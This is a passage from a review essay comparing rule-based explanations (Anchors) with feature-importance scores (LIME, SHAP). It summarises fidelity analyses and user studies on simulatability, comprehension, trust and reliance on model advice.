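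The index shows how badly a user would go wrong by reading an anchor as a list of the most important words. It does not show that Anchors gives wrong rules. Lopardo and Garreau themselves note that an anchor need not consist of the words that matter most.

*A Sea of Words* provides a better test, because it works out which words Anchors should select. The theory covers classifiers that add up

λ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼ *v*ⱼ *m*ⱼ

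and call a review positive if the total is above zero. Here *m*ⱼ is the number of times word *j* occurs, *v*ⱼ is larger for rarer words, and λⱼ is the word's coefficient. If an anchor fixes *a*ⱼ copies of word *j* and each other word survives with probability 1/2, the total is roughly normally distributed, and

precision ≈ Φ( [ λ₀ + ½ Σⱼ λⱼ*v*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ) ] / √[ ¼ Σⱼ λⱼ²*v*ⱼ²(*m*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ) ] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average total over the altered reviews, and the denominator is its standard deviation. Fixing a word with a large positive λⱼ*v*ⱼ raises the first and lowers the second. An exhaustive search therefore adds words in order of λⱼ*v*ⱼ until the rule is precise enough, provided that λ₀ is not too negative and the anchor covers no more than half the review.

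For a linear text classifier, a rule and a list of coefficients should name the same words, though the rule stops early. The rule is less certain to match a list of contributions, because the search adds words in an order that ignores how often each one occurs. If "nice" has a weight of 1 and occurs four times, and "superb" has a weight of 3 and occurs once, "nice" contributes more but the search adds "superb" first.

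Lopardo and colleagues also prove that the exhaustive search never includes a word that the model ignores. The actual software sometimes does, because it only estimates precisions from samples. To test the theory, they compared the software's anchors with the top words by λⱼ*v*ⱼ, again for logistic models, and measured the same kind of overlap as before.

| Positive reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
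|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Model less than 85% confident | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Model less than 75% confident | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When the model is confident, many short rules are precise enough, and the software picks among them more or less at random. Fewer rules qualify when the model is less confident, and the overlap rises. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from reviews with many valid anchors. This doesn't explain all of it, since the overlap on IMDB is only 0.59 even for the least confident predictions.

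Close to any one review, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, even though it is not linear overall. Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficients with the network's partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each word's value. For networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 on all positive reviews, and between 0.68 and 0.83 on those where the network was less than 75% confident.

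### Comparisons without a ranking

One can also test the words an explanation names by deleting text and measuring how the model's confidence changes. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) did this for LIME, SHAP and Anchors in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*. They measured how much confidence the model lost when only the named words remained (a smaller loss is better) and when only the named words were removed (a larger loss is better). In the tests below, all three methods named about the same share of each text. RoBERTa is a pre-trained language model.

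| Model and texts | Loss with only the named words (LIME / SHAP / Anchors) | Loss without the named words (LIME / SHAP / Anchors) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, restaurant reviews | 0.53 / 0.77 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.32 / 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.35 / 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.22 / 0.15 / 0.23 |
| Random forest, tweets | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.28 |
| Decision tree, tweets | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.80 |

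On the restaurant reviews, Anchors and LIME perform almost equally well, which supports the suspicion that the earlier index favoured rankings. With RoBERTa, LIME's result is closer to that of Anchors than to that of SHAP, so the results do not divide neatly between rule methods and score methods. On the tweets, Anchors does worse than LIME and SHAP when the named words are missing. This is expected if a tweet has two sufficient reasons, because deleting the words in one leaves the other intact, just as A keeps the loan without the guarantor.

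The first column is also slightly unfair to Anchors. Anchors tests a rule with about half of the other words still in place, whereas this test deletes all of them, so a rule can pass Anchors' test and fail this one.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) displayed rules and scores side by side in *XALIGN*. They trained a random forest of 200 trees on the German credit data to predict which applicants were bad risks. For each range of each feature, they counted how many of the forest's rules for "bad risk" used that range, and compared the counts with the average scores from LIME and two versions of SHAP. Both the rules and the scores linked "bad risk" to long loans, large loans and savings below 100 Deutsche Marks.

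Agreement between a rule and a score is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that either is faithful to the model. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that two scoring methods can agree even when neither is faithful, and the same could be true of a rule and a score.

For one feature, whether the applicant had other instalment plans, the rules pointed in the opposite direction from all three sets of scores. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this feature. The conflict may come from how they counted the rules, which were paths through the forest's trees rather than anchors for single applicants. A path that a few applicants follow adds as much to the count as one that hundreds follow, but it barely affects the average score.

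## Whether users can predict the model on new cases

A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its output on new cases. Researchers test an explanation by showing it to people and checking whether their predictions improve.

The result can depend heavily on the rules of the test. The loan classifier approves anyone with (steady income AND clean record) OR guarantor. Suppose a user has seen only the explanation for applicant B, who has the income and the record but no guarantor. The rule is "steady income and clean record, therefore approve". The surrogate that fits B closely is 0.81 income + 0.81 record + 0.19 guarantor − 0.65, where a total above 0.5 means approval. The user then predicts the decision for each of the eight kinds of applicant.

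| What the person uses | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, saying "I don't know" where it does not apply | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| The rule, flipping a coin where it does not apply | 5 on average | 3 on average | 0 |
| The scores | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The two best-known experiments differ in whether people could decline to predict. Ribeiro and colleagues let people say "I don't know" when they tested Anchors, which gives if-then rules, against LIME, which gives feature-importance scores. Of the predictions people chose to make, 100% were correct with rules and 62.5% with scores. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required an answer every time and found that the two kinds of explanation tied.

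### Simulated users

Before testing people, Ribeiro and colleagues tested simulated users, which are programs that apply an explanation mechanically. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of their three datasets about people. They then explained the models' predictions on one part of the data and had the simulated users apply each explanation to another part.

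With an anchor, the program made a prediction only for cases that met the conditions. With LIME, a "naive" program applied the weighted sum to every case, however different it was from the explained one. A "tuned" program predicted only when the weighted sum gave a probability above a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set this threshold separately for each model so that LIME's precision matched that of Anchors and the coverage of the two methods could be compared.

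| Data and model | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage | Naive LIME: precision | Tuned LIME: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6% | 10.7% | 81.0% | 21.6% |
| Income, trees | 96.2% | 9.7% | 81.0% | 20.2% |
| Income, network | 95.6% | 7.6% | 79.6% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism, logistic | 95.8% | 6.8% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism, trees | 94.8% | 4.8% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| Recidivism, network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 65.7% | 1.5% |
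| Lending, logistic | 99.7% | 28.6% | 80.2% | 12.2% |
| Lending, trees | 99.3% | 28.4% | 79.9% | 9.1% |
| Lending, network | 96.7% | 16.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

The anchors stayed close to their 95% target on real people's records that were not used in the search. The naive program is a weak baseline because LIME's surrogate was not designed to hold everywhere. The tuned program covered more cases than Anchors in five of the nine comparisons and fewer in four.

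LIME's scores therefore seem to carry about as much information about other cases as an anchor does, but it is hard to know when to rely on them. The right threshold ranged from 67% to 91%. Ribeiro and colleagues call the tuned thresholds "cheating" because they had to look at the answers to find them, which a real user could not do.

The table also shows that a single anchor covers few cases. For the neural network on the recidivism data, the average anchor applied to about one person in ninety. Several anchors can cover more cases if they are chosen well. Ribeiro and colleagues used a procedure that picks a set of explanations to cover as many cases as possible. For the boosted trees on the same data, ten explanations chosen this way raised coverage from about 5% to about 50%. Anchors covered more cases than LIME at the same precision when this procedure chose the explanations, but neither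 method was clearly better when they were chosen at random.

### Twenty-six students

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine learning course. For the income and recidivism data, each student looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations and then predicted its output for ten new people. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and once more after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and Anchors for the other. Students also predicted how a model would answer questions about two photographs. They were told to predict only when very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise.

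Each cell below gives the result with no explanation, with LIME and with Anchors, in that order.

| Task | User precision (%) | Cases answered (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 54.8 / 68.3 / 100 | 79.6 / 89.2 / 43.1 | 29.8 / 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Income, two explanations | – / 89.9 / 87.4 | – / 78.5 / 62.3 | – / 37.8 / 10.5 |
| Recidivism, one explanation | 83.1 / 98.1 / 97.8 | 63.5 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 35.7 / 24.6 / 14.4 |
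| Recidivism, two explanations | – / 72.9 / 95.8 | – / 63.1 / 45.4 | – / 24.4 / 19.2 |
| First photograph | 61.5 / 57.5 / 93.0 | 39.8 / 71.5 / 31.9 | 18.7 / 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second photograph | 68.4 / 76.3 / 98.9 | 30.8 / 54.2 / 27.3 | 13.9 / 11.1 / 3.7 |

Users were much more precise with anchors in four of the six comparisons. For the first photograph, students with LIME answered far more often than students with no explanation, but were less precise. Ribeiro and colleagues had predicted this error, in which people apply scores to cases that the scores do not fit.

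There are two exceptions to Anchors' advantage over LIME. With one explanation of the recidivism model, LIME matched Anchors on precision, and students answered more than twice as many cases with LIME. With two explanations of the income model, LIME was slightly ahead on precision and clearly ahead on cases answered. Oddly, a second anchor lowered precision on the income data from 100% to 87.4%, and a second LIME explanation lowered it on the recidivism data from 98.1% to 72.9%. Such large swings suggest that the individual figures are unreliable. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13 students. If so, the 100% for Anchors comes from only 56 confident predictions.

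Students were faster with Anchors in every comparison. Abstaining may explain part of the difference, since noticing that a rule does not apply takes less time than adding up weights. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors and 24 thought they would be more precise with it. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with Anchors.

### The price of saying "I don't know"

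User precision leaves out the cases that people decline to answer. Multiplying it by the share of cases they answered roughly estimates the share of all cases they got right. On the income data with one explanation, students with Anchors got about 43% of cases right and 0% wrong, while students with LIME got about 61% right and 28% wrong. Students without any explanation got about 44% right and 36% wrong, so the anchor prevented mistakes without adding right answers.

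| Task | LIME: right / wrong (% of all cases) | Anchors: right / wrong (% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 61 / 28 | 43 / 0 |
| Income, two explanations | 71 / 8 | 54 / 8 |
| Recidivism, one explanation | 54 / 1 | 24 / 1 |
| Recidivism, two explanations | 46 / 17 | 43 / 2 |
| First photograph | 41 / 30 | 30 / 2 |
| Second photograph | 41 / 13 | 27 / 0 |

Students gave more right answers with LIME than with Anchors in all six comparisons. Whether LIME served them better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Anchors is ahead in three comparisons and LIME in the other three. If each wrong answer cancels out two, Anchors is ahead in four.

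Ribeiro and colleagues defend user precision by arguing that people hardly understand a model if they are often confident but wrong about it. This seems right for a loan adviser, who does more harm by wrongly promising an approval than by promising nothing. It seems less convincing for a developer who wants a rough picture of the whole model and learns little about it from a rule that applies to 5% of cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies the explanations that language models write for their own answers, also computes precision only over the new questions that a person can answer from the explanation. Precision computed this way means little unless it is reported with coverage, the share of cases that people can predict.

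### A test in which everyone must answer

Hase and Bansal thought that earlier experiments had not isolated the effect of explanations, and they introduced four controls:

1. The cases that people predict are different from the cases they see explained, so the explanation cannot give away the answer.
2. People first study the same examples without explanations, which provides a baseline.
3. The model is wrong on half of the cases, so people cannot succeed by guessing the true answer.
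4. People must predict every case, so that a method gains nothing from very narrow explanations.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three people and tested ten others a second time with new data and a new method, leaving 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The models were neural networks, one classifying sentences from film reviews and the other predicting from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. The study included LIME, Anchors and three of Hase and Bansal's own methods.

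Each test had two parts, one on new cases and one on altered cases. For the new cases, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 others. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. For the altered cases, participants saw a case, the model's prediction for it and a changed version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the changed version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

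The table below shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. The *p*-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05. The first two rows combine both parts of the test, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Answers | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
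|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 (*p* = 0.83) | +1.7 (*p* = 0.70) |
| Income | 70.7% | +11.3 (*p* = 0.01) | +5.0 (*p* = 0.23) |
| New cases | 69.7% | +5.7 (*p* = 0.20) | +0.9 (*p* = 0.87) |
| Altered cases | 63.1% | +5.3 (*p* = 0.31) | +5.7 (*p* = 0.14) |

Only LIME's improvement on the income data is significant. With no explanation, all the people who worked with that data averaged about 71% accuracy. Adding each method's improvement to this shared average gives estimates of about 82% for LIME and 76% for Anchors, which are not the two groups' measured scores.

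Hase and Bansal's results don't show that LIME beat Anchors, because the study compared each method with no explanation, not with each other. The two improvements differ by about 6 points, with a combined margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. The study also tested ten combinations of method and dataset. If no explanation had any effect, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons reached a *p*-value as low as LIME's.

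Hase and Bansal also tested giving people both rules and scores. Their method showed LIME, Anchors and two other explanations together, but it raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. Participants also could not tell which explanations would help them. They rated LIME above Anchors on both datasets, unlike Ribeiro and colleagues' students, but there was no clear link between a high rating and a correct prediction.

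### Why the two experiments seem to conflict

The clearest difference is abstention. For one review that began "A bittersweet film", the model predicted "positive" and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version began "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied. A student in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment could have answered "I don't know", which would have been the correct use of the rule. Hase and Bansal's participants had to guess. (The model had changed its prediction to "negative". LIME was no help either, because it gave the words that had changed almost no weight.)

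We can estimate how much this matters by replacing every "I don't know" in the students' results with a coin flip. Averaged over the four income and recidivism comparisons, accuracy would be about 69% with Anchors and 72% with LIME. Forcing people to answer would remove the advantage of Anchors, and could explain much of the apparent conflict. People might do better than a coin flip, since they know something about incomes and criminal records.

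In the part on altered cases, a participant could have taken a broken rule as a clue that the model's prediction had changed. Half of the alterations changed the prediction. If an anchor has no exceptions, every alteration that changed the prediction must have broken at least one of the anchor's conditions, while an alteration that left it unchanged may have broken none. A broken condition therefore makes a changed prediction more likely than not, and a participant who reasoned this way would have got the "teary" review right. But this depends on how Hase and Bansal selected the alterations, and the rule does not specify what the model predicts when its conditions are not met.

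Ribeiro and colleagues' students also had just one or two explanations to apply, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants saw 16 and had to predict from memory. Some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. Sixteen anchors, each with its own conditions, may be harder to remember than a general impression formed from 16 lists of scores, such as that being married counts towards a high income. Hase and Bansal also did not choose the examples for coverage, and they accept that both LIME and Anchors might have done better on new cases if they had.

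The choice of test cases may also have put rules at a disadvantage. Ribeiro and colleagues drew theirs at random, while half of Hase and Bansal's were cases the model got wrong. Such cases are often close to the model's decision boundary, where anchors tend to be long and cover few other cases. Neither experiment shows how much this mattered.

Both experiments were also small. Hase and Bansal averaged about four tests for each combination of method and dataset, so chance alone could explain the difference between LIME and Anchors.

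### Machines in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with a trained program. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks, which they call agents, to predict an income model's output from a case and its explanation. They trained the agents on between 16 and 1,000 examples, then tested them on new ones.

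| What the agent sees with each case | 16 examples | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| LIME, including the surrogate's prediction | 94.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| SHAP | 94.5% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents' results corroborate Hase and Bansal's finding, because LIME again came first and Anchors second. This is weak support, since the agents had a different task. They saw an explanation of the case they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately ruled out for new cases. LIME's explanation nearly revealed the answer, because it included the surrogate's prediction for that case. The agents that used Anchors received the rule's conditions but not the class it predicts.

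When Chen and colleagues kept only LIME's weights, LIME fell slightly below Anchors with up to 100 examples, although the differences were within the margins of error. LIME was ahead again with 1,000 examples. SHAP did well because an agent can learn to recover the model's output by adding up the scores. The human results that Chen and colleagues used for comparison included answers about altered cases as well as new ones.

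Without special training, language models can stand in for people, but they have a similar weakness. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers with the help of LIME scores and other explanations. On several datasets, the language models agreed with the classifier over 70% of the time when they saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the cases, they must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes. Three of the four improved a little with explanations.

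Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", which stopped the language models from solving the task themselves. But the best of the explanations they compared only revealed which class each label stood for, and contained no information about how the classifier worked. Although they did not test rules, their results are a reason to distrust any ranking of explanations that comes only from simulated people.

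### Rules and weights that cover every case

Few recent studies test both if-then rules and feature-importance scores on new cases with real people. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) included Anchors, LIME and SHAP, but its questions were about the decision being explained, not new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares scores put into words with reasons that a language model writes itself, but doesn't test rules.

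*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports the closest experiment, with 340 people. The researchers trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms, and explained each network as a whole with either a small decision tree or a weighted sum. A third group saw a mixture of the two. Both explanations apply to every case, so abstention was not a factor, and the researchers made sure that both agreed with the network on 90% of the cases they used. Participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory.

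On the mushroom data, people who could see the explanation predicted the model correctly 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. On the wine data, people who worked from memory were right 63.9% of the time with rules and 72.3% with weights. Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships, which suit a tree, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

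With rules, accuracy fell by 15 points on mushrooms and 11 on wine when the tree was out of view, while people with weights did about as well either way. Interviews with 24 students suggest that the tree was harder to remember. Students had to recall each feature and its exact cut-off in the right order, and some remembered the wrong number. Many of those with weights did no arithmetic and remembered only that, for example, a large width counted against one class. These findings support the idea that Hase and Bansal put Anchors at a disadvantage by not letting people look back, although a tree for a whole model is not the same as 16 separate anchors.

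Participants also had to change one feature so that the network would give the other class. On the wine data they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules, and on the mushroom data there was no significant difference. People with rules tended to make smaller changes. The rules state the cut-offs of a tree that only approximates the network, so moving a wine just past a cut-off often failed to change the network's answer.

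### LIME and SHAP can lead to different predictions

The experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Hase and Bansal used LIME, so their results may not apply to SHAP. Chen and colleagues showed people the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture and asked whether the predicted price would rise if the item were longer. Groups of 20 people answered correctly 69.4% of the time with LIME, 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% with no explanation. LIME's weights estimate how the output changes near the case, which is what people had to judge, whereas a SHAP value compares the case with an average.

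The choice between LIME and SHAP may matter less for predicting the class of an entirely new case. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people with a technical background explanations of a model that sorts homes into three price classes. They hid the names of the features because people in a trial run had relied on their own beliefs about things like crime rates. Participants predicted the model's output for new homes equally well with LIME and SHAP. When the researchers added explanations of misclassified homes and counterfactual cases, predictions improved with both methods and were then better with LIME than with SHAP.

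## Whether users understand the decision and act on it better

A loan officer who receives a classifier's recommendation needs to understand it and decide whether to follow it, but rarely needs to predict what the classifier would do with other applicants. Some experiments therefore ask people about the decision in front of them, and others let people decide a case themselves with the model's advice. The two kinds of experiment can give different results, because someone may know exactly why a model approved an applicant and still follow the model when it is wrong.

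### Picking out the features that mattered

Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, tested rules, scores and counterfactuals on 280 people recruited online. Half judged how likely defendants were to reoffend, and half judged people's risk of obesity. A neural network helped them by sorting each case into one of four levels. It was right 67% of the time on reoffending and 78% on obesity. Each participant saw LIME scores, an Anchors rule, a counterfactual or no explanation, and each explanation came as either a chart or a bulleted list. Across the two tasks, this made 14 groups of 20 people.

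Each participant worked through four cases. For each one, they made their own prediction, then saw the network's prediction and the explanation. They then ticked the features they thought the network had used, and could change their prediction afterward. Precision here is the share of ticked features that the explanation had named, and recall is the share of the explanation's features that the participant ticked.

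On the obesity task, median precision was 0.9 with rules, just over 0.5 with scores and about 0.3 with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals did no better than no explanation. The type of explanation significantly affected precision on both the obesity and recidivism tasks (*p* < 0.001 for each).

People can score well on this measure by repeating what they have just read. For applicant A in the loan example, the rule includes only the guarantor, while the SHAP scores cover all three features.

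| Features ticked for A | Against the rule: precision / recall | Against the scores: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.33 |
| All three | 0.33 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Someone who reads the rule and still ticks all three features is right about what the classifier uses but gets a precision of only 0.33. Delaunay accepts a version of this point for counterfactuals, which include only the changes that would reverse the decision. In one obesity example, the counterfactual included two of the 15 features, the rule three and the scores five. People shown counterfactuals probably added features they already thought mattered, since the explanation didn't rule them out.

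Participants who saw scores may have lost precision in a similar way. The display grouped the weakest features under "Other features" with a small combined score, so they could reasonably tick one of them as a feature the network had used.

People took in the rules best and added little of their own. This result still matters, because an explanation that people cannot repeat a moment later will not help them much.

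The rules in this study also included confidence percentages. In one example, a family history of obesity alone predicted "obese" with 50% confidence, which rose to 71% when an age range was added and then to 90% with a lack of exercise. A rule presented this way is similar to a short list of scores, so the result may not apply to rules without percentages.

### Six displays of the same decisions

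*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reached nearly the opposite ranking. Its main experiment had 438 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning. Each saw the same seven loan decisions, explained with one of six displays. Two displays showed SHAP scores, one as a "waterfall" of separate bars and the other as a single "force" bar. The others were LIME's bar chart, a coloured table from the software package ELI5, an Anchors rule, and ceteris-paribus profiles, which plot how the output changes when one feature changes.

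Participants answered questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". The comprehension score below is the number of correct answers. The other two columns add up their answers to questions about the model's fairness and how much they trusted it.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
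|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Anchors came last on comprehension, but two of the three questions were about the size and direction of each feature's effect, which a rule does not include. Because these questions favoured signed scores and Delaunay's question favoured short explanations, neither experiment shows that one kind of explanation gives a better understanding in general.

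The differences among the score displays come from their design, because the researchers gave all the displays the same feature order and contribution values, SHAP's by default. People in the "LIME" group were therefore reading SHAP's numbers in LIME's layout, and they did about five points better than people who read them in ELI5's table. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added explicit values that appeared when a participant moved the mouse over the ceteris-paribus profiles. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium effect.

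People were poor judges of their own understanding in both studies. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the correlation between how well people felt they understood and their measured comprehension was only 0.33. Delaunay found no correlation. People given rules reported understanding the obesity network better while they looked at the explanation (*p* < 0.05), but the final questionnaires showed no significant differences in understanding, trust or satisfaction between explanation types. Some participants who received no explanation did not seem to notice that one was missing.

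### Understanding a biased model

The researchers deliberately made the loan model behind the six displays biased by training it on census data without any fairness constraint. In a test, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). The relationship is weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001).

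The reason seems to be that people who understood the model noticed the bias. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. When the analysis controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had almost no effect on trust.

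Correlations like these could have other causes, so the researchers ran three more experiments with another 380 people. Two results fit the explanation. The explicit values that improved comprehension also made people see slightly more bias (0.22 standard deviations) and trust the model slightly less (0.26). When the researchers replaced the biased model with a fairer one and kept the display the same, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations.

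In the last experiment, the researchers changed only the display. One version showed extra plots when users hovered the mouse over it, and the other was as simple as possible. People with the busier version saw less bias in the model and trusted it about 0.2 standard deviations more, although the model was equally biased and their comprehension was nearly the same. A lender could therefore increase trust in an unfair model by choosing a cluttered explanation.

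Trust is a bad measure of an explanation because a good explanation should lower trust in a model that approves 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Trust also depends heavily on self-interest. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they thought that it would give them a loan, or that it would rightly refuse them one, a far larger difference than any the researchers produced by changing the display.

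### What readers add to importance scores

To understand an explanation, people also have to know what it leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people and two models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Both models were simple enough to guarantee accurate explanations, so any mistake was the participant's.

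Participants saw four explanations: the model itself, a plot of how its prediction changed with two of the features, a counterfactual, and a bar chart of how important each feature was to the whole model. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be determined from the explanation. For the bar chart, one of the undetermined statements was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how important each feature was but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

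People understood the bar chart and the plot best, but they also misread these two most often. Those who misread an explanation tended to be overconfident, and those who recognised its limits were less confident. Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations can mislead people because they seem so clear.

LIME and SHAP scores have the signs missing from this bar chart, but people can read too much into signed scores too. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people drew conclusions about the whole model from the scores for single decisions.

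The study did not test rules, which probably lead readers to a different mistake. A reader may conclude from the rule "guarantor, therefore approve" that the classifier refuses everyone without a guarantor, but it approves Applicant B, who has none.

### Text or chart

Most software shows scores as bar charts and rules as text, so a study comparing scores with rules can easily end up comparing charts with text. Delaunay avoided this by presenting every type of explanation as both a chart and text. On the obesity task, people given scores or rules recalled more of the explanation's features when they read it as text, while charts worked better for counterfactuals.

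Among people who initially disagreed with the network about obesity, those shown charts gained more confidence after seeing its prediction and explanation (*p* < 0.01). Delaunay suspects this is because charts look as if they took more work. For rules, text led to better recall but charts led more people to adopt the network's answer, so a designer who picks the more convincing format may pick the one people understand less well. Neither the recall effect nor the confidence effect was significant on the recidivism task, which had only eight features to choose from and on which people may have had fewer beliefs of their own.

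The format can matter more than the method that produces the scores. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (Nabli, Sukpanichnant and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations from a tool that estimates cancer risk with members of the public and medical students. It compared SHAP charts with scores from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, shown both as charts and as text. If people prefer the Occlusion-1 scores only when they come as text, then comparing only SHAP charts with Occlusion-1 text would lead researchers to attribute to the method a preference that is really for the format.

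### Decisions made with advice

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested whether explanations help people decide on loan applications. Their 288 participants accepted or rejected applications described by 11 features. One group decided without help from the AI, a random forest. A second group saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all this plus one type of explanation each: SHAP scores, an Anchors rule, three counterfactuals, or three similar applications with the AI's predictions for them.

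After eight practice applications with feedback, participants decided eight more and earned a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision. Cau and Spano chose these eight so that the AI was right on only five, to see whether people would follow wrong advice.

Cau and Spano expected scores to help most. The estimated increase in the odds of a correct decision was about 40% for scores (*p* = 0.035) and about 48% for counterfactuals (*p* = 0.015). Neither was significant, because they had set a threshold of 0.01 to allow for testing several hypotheses. The effects of rules and similar applications were even further from significance. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

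Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve found them hard to understand or complained that they gave no reasoning. One objected that "some rules had more information than others", which happens whenever an anchor needs more conditions for some applicants than for others. Eight people praised the scores, but ten wanted to know more, such as where the weights came from.

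The AI's stated confidence mattered far more than the type of explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4. On the two applications where the AI's recommendation was wrong but its stated confidence was high, only 27% and 15% of participants decided correctly. Over all eight applications, people who had the AI's help were right about 52% of the time, but would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

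A good explanation should help people reject wrong advice without making them doubt right advice. A follow-up analysis provides tentative evidence that counterfactuals did this. On the usual reading of its estimates, they more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and barely changed them when it was right. Cau and Spano describe the result less favourably, as a trade-off in which counterfactuals sometimes confuse people when the AI is right. The analysis was exploratory and included only three applications on which the AI was wrong. Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than scores, even though counterfactuals may have been more useful.

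Some styles of explanation encourage over-reliance, or following advice when it is wrong, more than others. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 659 people to identify handwritten digits and 665 people to judge whether reviews were good, average or bad. The AI's suggestion was wrong in half of the cases. Participants saw no explanation or one of three styles: similar examples from the training data, a picture or text with the influential parts highlighted (which resembles feature-importance scores), or a statement of the features that led to the answer (which resembles a rule).

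Similar examples led to over-reliance in both experiments and were the most persuasive style even when the AI was wrong. The effects of the other two styles depended on the task and on how uncertain the AI was, so neither was clearly safer. The statements were not rules in the sense of Anchors. For digits, a neural network wrote them as sentences, and for reviews, they came from LIME's output. Cau and Spano mention a similar result from a stock-trading experiment, where people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when shown examples than when shown scores or rules.

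Delaunay also recorded how often people dropped their own prediction for the network's. On the obesity task, people shown scores or rules did so less often than people shown counterfactuals or no explanation, but the type of explanation had a significant effect only in combination with the format. The study did not measure whether people ended up right, so switching less often could have meant healthy caution or worse decisions.

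### Counterfactuals with ranges

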